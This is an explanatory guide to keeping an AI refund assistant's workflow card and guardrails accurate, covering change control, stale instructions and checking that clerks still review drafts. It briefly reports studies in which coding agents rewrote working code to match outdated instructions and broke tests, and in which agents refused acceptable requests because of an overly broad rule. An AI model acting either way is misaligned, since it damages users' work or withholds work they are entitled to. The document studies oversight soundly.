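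The records will often show what she did but not why. The manager should keep any restriction she can't explain, including the line about headphones, until somebody finds the reason for it. Deleting a necessary rule may do far more harm than keeping a pointless one for a month, which takes up some of the supervisor's time.

The workflow should then restart with narrower powers than it had. OpenAI's *Workflow adoption planner* (2026) is meant for introducing a new workflow, but its advice also suits one whose builder is gone, because the people taking over know about as little. It recommends starting with a limited group and scope, keeping the owner and the manual fallback visible, tracking how often people override the AI, and pausing if an approval is missing or a risk is unresolved. The retailer might begin with unopened returns under €50 and leave headphones, vouchers and missing parcels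 to the clerks. If the clerks correct few drafts in two weeks and pass a transfer test on the reconstructed card, the manager can add one kind of case at a time, so that she can tell which addition caused any errors.

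## Keeping the documents correct and controlling changes

Each time the manager lets the refund assistant handle another kind of case, somebody has to update the card. Otherwise the next clerk will learn the old restrictions and may pass them on to a successor. A card can also become wrong while nobody is working on it.

### How a correct card becomes wrong

A card usually becomes wrong when something it describes changes and nobody updates the text. For example, the AI provider updates the model, and the new version stops flagging opened headphones, although the card still lists the AI's instructions as a safeguard. A clerk shortens the prompt to get briefer replies and cuts the line about staff remarks. The deputy moves to another department, and her old number stays on the card.

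Sometimes the practice changes instead. Suppose the card requires clerks to read the customer's message before the draft. During a busy November they start reading the draft first, and by spring nobody remembers the old order. A newcomer who follows the card is slow, so a colleague shows him how everyone else does it. An owner who notices the mismatch may want to change the card to fit the practice, which would make a bad habit the official procedure. But clerks sometimes find a better way of working, and the owner can't tell which has happened unless she knows why the rule exists.

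### Evidence from software projects

The closest evidence comes from agent instruction files. Software projects usually keep these files in the same repository as the code, with a dated history of every change, so researchers can see when a file stopped matching the code.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 statements about where a file or folder is, taken from 3,602 instruction files in 3,346 open-source projects. A program could not find 5.3% of these locations, but when Ghimire reviewed a sample of the missing ones by hand, only 42% were real errors. Many of the others were never meant as locations in the repository. The researchers therefore estimate that 2.2% of the statements were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' introductory files for human readers.

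The study also followed 44,732 statements that were correct when written. Over a follow-up that typically lasted less than two months, 2.6% became wrong because a file or folder disappeared. Developers corrected 61% of these, usually in the same saved change that altered the code. The rest were still wrong when the study ended, typically 59 days after the code had changed. People seem to correct a document while they make the change or leave it for months, so the retailer should treat a change as unfinished until the card matches it.

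The instruction files also contained 184 checkable rules about which parts of a program may use which others. Existing code broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. Some of them described a goal rather than current practice. For example, one project's file forbade a library that the team was "actively removing", while 132 places in the code still used it. A new colleague would ask about this, but an AI agent gets only the rule and 132 counterexamples. These rules resemble guardrails more than file locations do, so the 18% is probably the more useful warning. Before adding a rule to the card, the owner should check whether staff already follow it. If they don't, she should mark it as a goal and give a date.

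Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used an existing documentation checker on 356 projects to look for names of functions, files and other code elements that had disappeared since a project first saved its instruction file. They found at least one outdated name in 23.0% of the projects, although only 1.27% of the 18,048 names they could check were outdated. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and judged 32 to be errors. The checker also missed names that developers added in later edits, so Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise rate.

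Even a low error rate per statement can leave errors in many documents. If a card contains 40 statements and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

### Why old instructions stay

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life. Developers seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of removals happened when somebody replaced most of a file at once, and the file usually grew again afterwards. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read 100 later edits to instruction files by hand. Of these, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any.

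Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add an instruction, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. In simplified form:

chance of deletion ≈ chance that somebody still knows the reason × chance that the instruction is no longer needed

If people forget reasons quickly enough, many useless instructions will stay permanently. The data fit this account. Developers deleted old instructions less often than new ones, whereas they would have deleted old ones more often if instructions simply wore out. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. This is a correlation, and they may feel freer to cut their own text. Ghimire and Damian also cite *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, for the finding that 74% of directives give no reason.

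Removing an instruction to see what happens is a poor substitute for knowing the reason for it, because two instructions may guard against the same harm. If the retailer drops only the supervisor's morning check for injuries, the clerks may catch every case that month. If it drops only the clerks' check, the supervisor may catch them all. Each check would then look unnecessary, even though the retailer could miss cases if it dropped both. Testing every combination of 39 instructions, the number in a typical file, would take about 550 billion trials.

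### How far an office resembles a software project

The problem is probably larger in an office than in a software project. A program can check a documented file location against the code, but it can't check whether a clerk reads the message first. An agent that looks in a missing folder also gets an error, whereas if the injury rule is missing, the AI still writes a polite letter and no error appears. However, code changes much more often than a refund policy, so a software project's instruction file has more chances to go out of date.

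Most of these projects are also open source, and companies may do worse. About 38% of the files in Ghimire and Damian's study never changed after they were created. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) cite 73.8% for AI configuration files in 441 company repositories. The samples differ in other ways, so company habits may not explain the whole gap. The error rates therefore don't apply to workflow cards, but Chakrabarti's explanation plausibly does, since people forget why they wrote a rule, whatever the rule covers.

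### One limit in five places

Finance discovers a run of fraudulent claims of €60 to €95 and wants to cut the clerks' limit from €100 to €50. The €100 figure appears on the workflow card, in the prompt, in the payment system's settings, in the runbook's instructions for working by hand, and on the training slides.

| Place | What happens if nobody changes it |
|---|---|
| Card | Clerks approve €70, the payment system refuses, and they report a fault. An administrator reads the card and sets the limit back to €100. |
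| Prompt | The AI drafts a €70 refund without marking it for the supervisor, and the customer may get a promise the clerk had no authority to make. |
| Payment setting | Nothing looks wrong, but a clerk who forgets the new limit can still pay €80. |
| Runbook | Nothing happens until the AI is down. Then the payment system refuses dozens of refunds on the team's busiest day. |
| Training slides | The next new clerk learns the old limit, perhaps a year later. |

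The payment setting is the worst one to miss, because every document is correct and no error appears. If somebody has a 95% chance of remembering each of the five places, they have a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of changing them all, so almost one change in four would leave an old figure somewhere.

An old figure may do no harm until a task leads somebody to it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), an instruction file named an outdated folder. When a vague fault report pointed towards that folder, one model used it in all 20 runs and another in 19. When the report named the faulty function, the models used the folder in 4 and 12 runs respectively. The runbook's old limit may likewise do no harm until the AI stops, because clerks read that page only then.

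The retailer also can't rely on an AI to choose the right figure when two conflict. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which an outdated instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. They had two coding agents add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

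Xu and Wu think this happens because models learn to give instructions priority over anything they look up while working. The outdated file counts as an instruction, but the agent finds the code by opening files, so it gives the code less weight. An old limit in the refund assistant's prompt could therefore override the new limit in a policy document it looks up.

Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The retailer shouldn't copy this sentence, because in these projects the code was always the source to follow. In an office, the equivalent would be to do whatever the clerks do, including reading the draft first. A better instruction would be to follow the approved limit, apply the lower figure if two conflict, and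 report the conflict. Xu and Wu did not test that wording, so the retailer would have to test it.

### Keeping one authoritative record

Copies of the same guidance tend to diverge. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects that keep separate files for different AI agents. The guidance differed in 16.1% of the pairs. For example, one project told some agents to check code formatting with one tool and others to use a different one. Some of these differences may be deliberate, but a later reader can't easily tell which.

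The retailer can avoid most of this by storing the limit once, with its scope, reason, approver and effective date. Software copies the figure from this record into the prompt and the card, and into the payment system if that system allows it. The runbook and slides refer to "the clerks' limit on the card" without giving a number. If someone still has to change a setting by hand, the record includes where the setting is and who changes it.

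This kind of reference works for people but less reliably for an AI. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent may ignore a document if its instructions give only the location and don't explain what the document is for and when to read it. Putting the figure itself in the prompt is therefore safer.

*Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared record for all of a company's AI agents. In the paper's example, a company accepts invoices that differ from the order by less than €250, then lowers the threshold to €100. If each agent has a separate prompt, somebody has to find and change every copy of the threshold, whereas one change to the shared record should reach all the agents.

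The memory stores each rule as a separate entry that gives the rule's source, when it applies, what to do and why the rule exists. When somebody supplies a new policy document, software extracts the rules and looks for duplicates and conflicts with stored rules. A human expert then accepts, edits or rejects each proposed change. While working, an agent describes its current case and receives the rules that apply.

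Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested this with an invented company, nine documents, 11 rules and ten purchase requests. They ran each request four times with each of two models. Without any documents, both models acted correctly 30% of the time. With ordinary document search they reached 70% and 80%, and with the shared memory 88% and 95%. The search missed a finance rule that every purchase needs a cost centre, because a request for notebooks doesn't resemble a finance policy. Most of the memory's remaining errors were refusals of acceptable requests, caused by an overly broad entry.

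This was a small test by employees of a business-software company. Nobody changed a rule during it, so it supports storing rules in this form more than it supports the claim that one update reaches every agent. The researchers say the memory guides agents without formally constraining them, so the retailer would still need the payment block. A shared record can also spread mistakes. If somebody types €500 instead of €50, the prompt, the card and the payment system will all be wrong within minutes.

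### Who may change a guardrail

US chemical plants have had to control such changes for decades. Paragraph (l) of the process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, except like-for-like replacements. Before a change, the plant must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, which operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must authorise it. It must also train the affected workers before restarting and update its documents.

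The retailer can fit the same questions on half a page.

| Question | Entry for the refund limit |
|---|---|
| What changes, and why? | €100 becomes €50 per order, including vouchers; finance found fraud between €60 and €95 |
| Why does the present limit exist? | No employee should give away more alone |
| Who proposes and who approves? | Finance proposes; the workflow owner approves |
| What else does it affect? | The supervisor's workload; waiting times |
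| Where does the figure appear? | Card, prompt, payment setting, runbook, slides |
| What must work first? | The test cases, and a refused €51 test payment from a clerk's login |
| Who must know beforehand? | All five clerks, the supervisor and IT |
| When does it start and end? | 1 March; permanent |

Anyone should be able to propose a change, including the newest clerk, who may be the first to notice an awkward rule. The people named on the card approve it, but nobody should approve their own proposal alone.

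Even a stricter limit can do harm. If 5% of the 2,000 monthly refunds exceed €100 and 20% exceed €50, lowering the limit from €100 to €50 will send the supervisor 400 cases a month instead of 100. At three minutes each, the extra 300 will take her 15 hours. Without that extra time, she may start approving refunds without checking them, and the new limit will protect the retailer less than the old one did.

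Anyone who proposes loosening or removing a guardrail must first try to find out why it was added. If the old prompts, the emails and the longest-serving clerk can't explain it, the owner can relax the rule for a small share of cases and have somebody check every one of those cases. A month without problems is only weak evidence that the rule is unnecessary, because another rule may be catching the same errors.

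For the refund limit, the test cases should include refunds of exactly €50 and €50.01, and a €40 refund with a €20 voucher. They should also include the old cases about injuries and headphones, because editing one line of a prompt may change how the AI handles the others. Anyone can correct a spelling mistake on the card without approval, but even a small edit to the prompt needs the tests, since rewording can affect how often the AI follows a rule.

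A temporary exception needs an end date that software enforces. When the head of sales asks again for a €250 limit in December, the owner and finance might allow two experienced clerks to approve up to €150 until 6 January. The payment system then restores the normal limit automatically, and on 7 January somebody tries a payment just above it to check that it works. An extension needs a new request. Without an end date, a clerk who joins in February will mistake the Christmas limit for the normal one.

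In an emergency, the duty supervisor should be able to tighten a rule immediately, for instance by holding every refund on one product. The owner can review the decision the next working day.

### When to review the card

The workflow card should list events that prompt a review as well as a review date, since a new payment system may arrive the day after a scheduled review.

| Event | What to check |
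|---|---|
| A new owner, deputy or operator | Names, phone numbers and logins; which rules the person leaving would drop |
| A new model version or an edited prompt | The old test cases |
| A new order or payment system | Everything the card relies on, and what the AI's key permits |
| A new law or company policy | Each limit it affects, and the reason for that limit |
| An incident, near miss or stop | Whether the card covered it and whether the clerks followed the card |
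| The supervisor approves nearly every case a rule sends her | Whether the rule still has a purpose |
| Clerks reject far fewer drafts than before | Whether they still check them |
| A year with none of these | The whole card, against the way clerks work |

A change of staff is an especially good time to remove rules as well as add them. Chakrabarti's data suggest that the person who wrote an instruction is the most willing to delete it. If so, the retailer's best chance to shorten the card is during the builder's last week.

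The last row has a precedent in paragraph (f)(3) of the process-safety rule. Chemical plants must review their operating procedures as often as necessary to keep them in line with current practice, and certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. Because a manager could sign such a certificate without watching anyone work, the owner should first watch two clerks handle ten cases each and write down every difference between what they do and what the card says.

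### Finding out whether clerks still check

A team of five clerks rejects 6% of the AI's drafts, or 120 a month. Two of the clerks leave, and three months later the team rejects 0.5%, or 10 a month. The AI may have improved or the clerks may have stopped checking, and the approval records look the same in either case.

If clerks rarely reject good drafts, the relation is roughly:

share rejected = share of drafts that are faulty × share of faulty drafts that clerks catch

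Suppose clerks originally caught 90% of faulty drafts, so about 6.7% of drafts were faulty. If they still catch 90%, only about 0.6% of drafts are now faulty, and roughly one faulty draft a month gets through. If the AI is no better than before, clerks now catch only 7.5% of faulty drafts, and about 123 a month get through.

The owner can tell these apart by adding 20 drafts with known faults to the month's queue, marked so that the system can't pay or send them. Clerks who still catch 90% of errors will reject about 18, and clerks who catch 7.5% will reject one or two. If they reject 10, both things have probably happened, with clerks catching about half of the errors and the AI getting about 1% of drafts wrong. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted drafts, the clerks' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

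The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Any clerk who reads the draft would notice a €4,000 refund for a toaster, but she would have to compare the draft with the order to catch a refund for an item the customer kept. As with the new clerk's invented stop cases, the owner should tell the team about the planted errors but not when to expect them. She should also rule out more ordinary possible explanations, such as new clerks correcting bad drafts themselves without recording a rejection.

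A supervisor could also recheck 100 approved drafts, which takes a little over three hours at two minutes each. If checking had lapsed, about six would be faulty. This avoids inventing cases, but the supervisor may miss the same errors as the clerks, and 100 ordinary drafts will seldom include an injury. Planted cases can also test the guardrails that rarely apply.

### When the card grows too long or a rule outlives its purpose

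This maintenance tends to add text, because somebody proposes another rule after each incident and nobody wants to delete one that might matter. A clerk with forty limits listed beside her queue will probably stop reading them, including the one about injuries.

Chakrabarti tested whether recording the reason for each instruction helps. An AI model repeatedly revised a prompt for a second model, learning the hidden requirements only from reports of failures. In some trials, the first model could attach a note to each instruction giving its reason for adding it, but the second model never saw the notes. After 51 rounds, the prompts without notes had about three times as many instructions as the original, while those with notes had almost the same number as the original. Both kinds met 44% of the requirements, so in this test the notes kept the prompts shorter but didn't make them work better.

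In a shorter test, models given wrong reasons, in notes from unrelated tasks, kept their prompts just as short but met about five percentage points fewer requirements. If nobody knows why a rule is on the card, the owner should write "reason unknown" instead of guessing, because a successor may delete a necessary rule once the guessed reason no longer applies.

Rewriting the card from scratch is risky too. In 11 real projects, developers had rewritten their instruction files and cut them by about three-quarters. AI agents using the shorter files followed 37.5% of the instructions relevant to their tasks, down from 42.1%. When an AI model reconstructed the reasons for the instructions before pruning the files, agents followed 44.2%. Chakrabarti still recommends involving a person in deletions and never deleting safety-relevant instructions automatically. An AI can suggest which entries on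 the card look obsolete, but the card's owner has to decide which to delete.

Keeping a rule that is no longer needed also wastes time. The supervisor spends an hour a day on opened headphones, about 250 hours a year, and customers wait for refunds that she nearly always approves. Once returns staff start checking serial numbers, the owner can run both checks for a month and compare the results. If no counterfeits arrive that month, she can send a known fake through the returns desk to see whether anyone stops it. If someone does, she removes the rule from the card and the prompt, and leaves a dated note in the record in case the warehouse stops checking.
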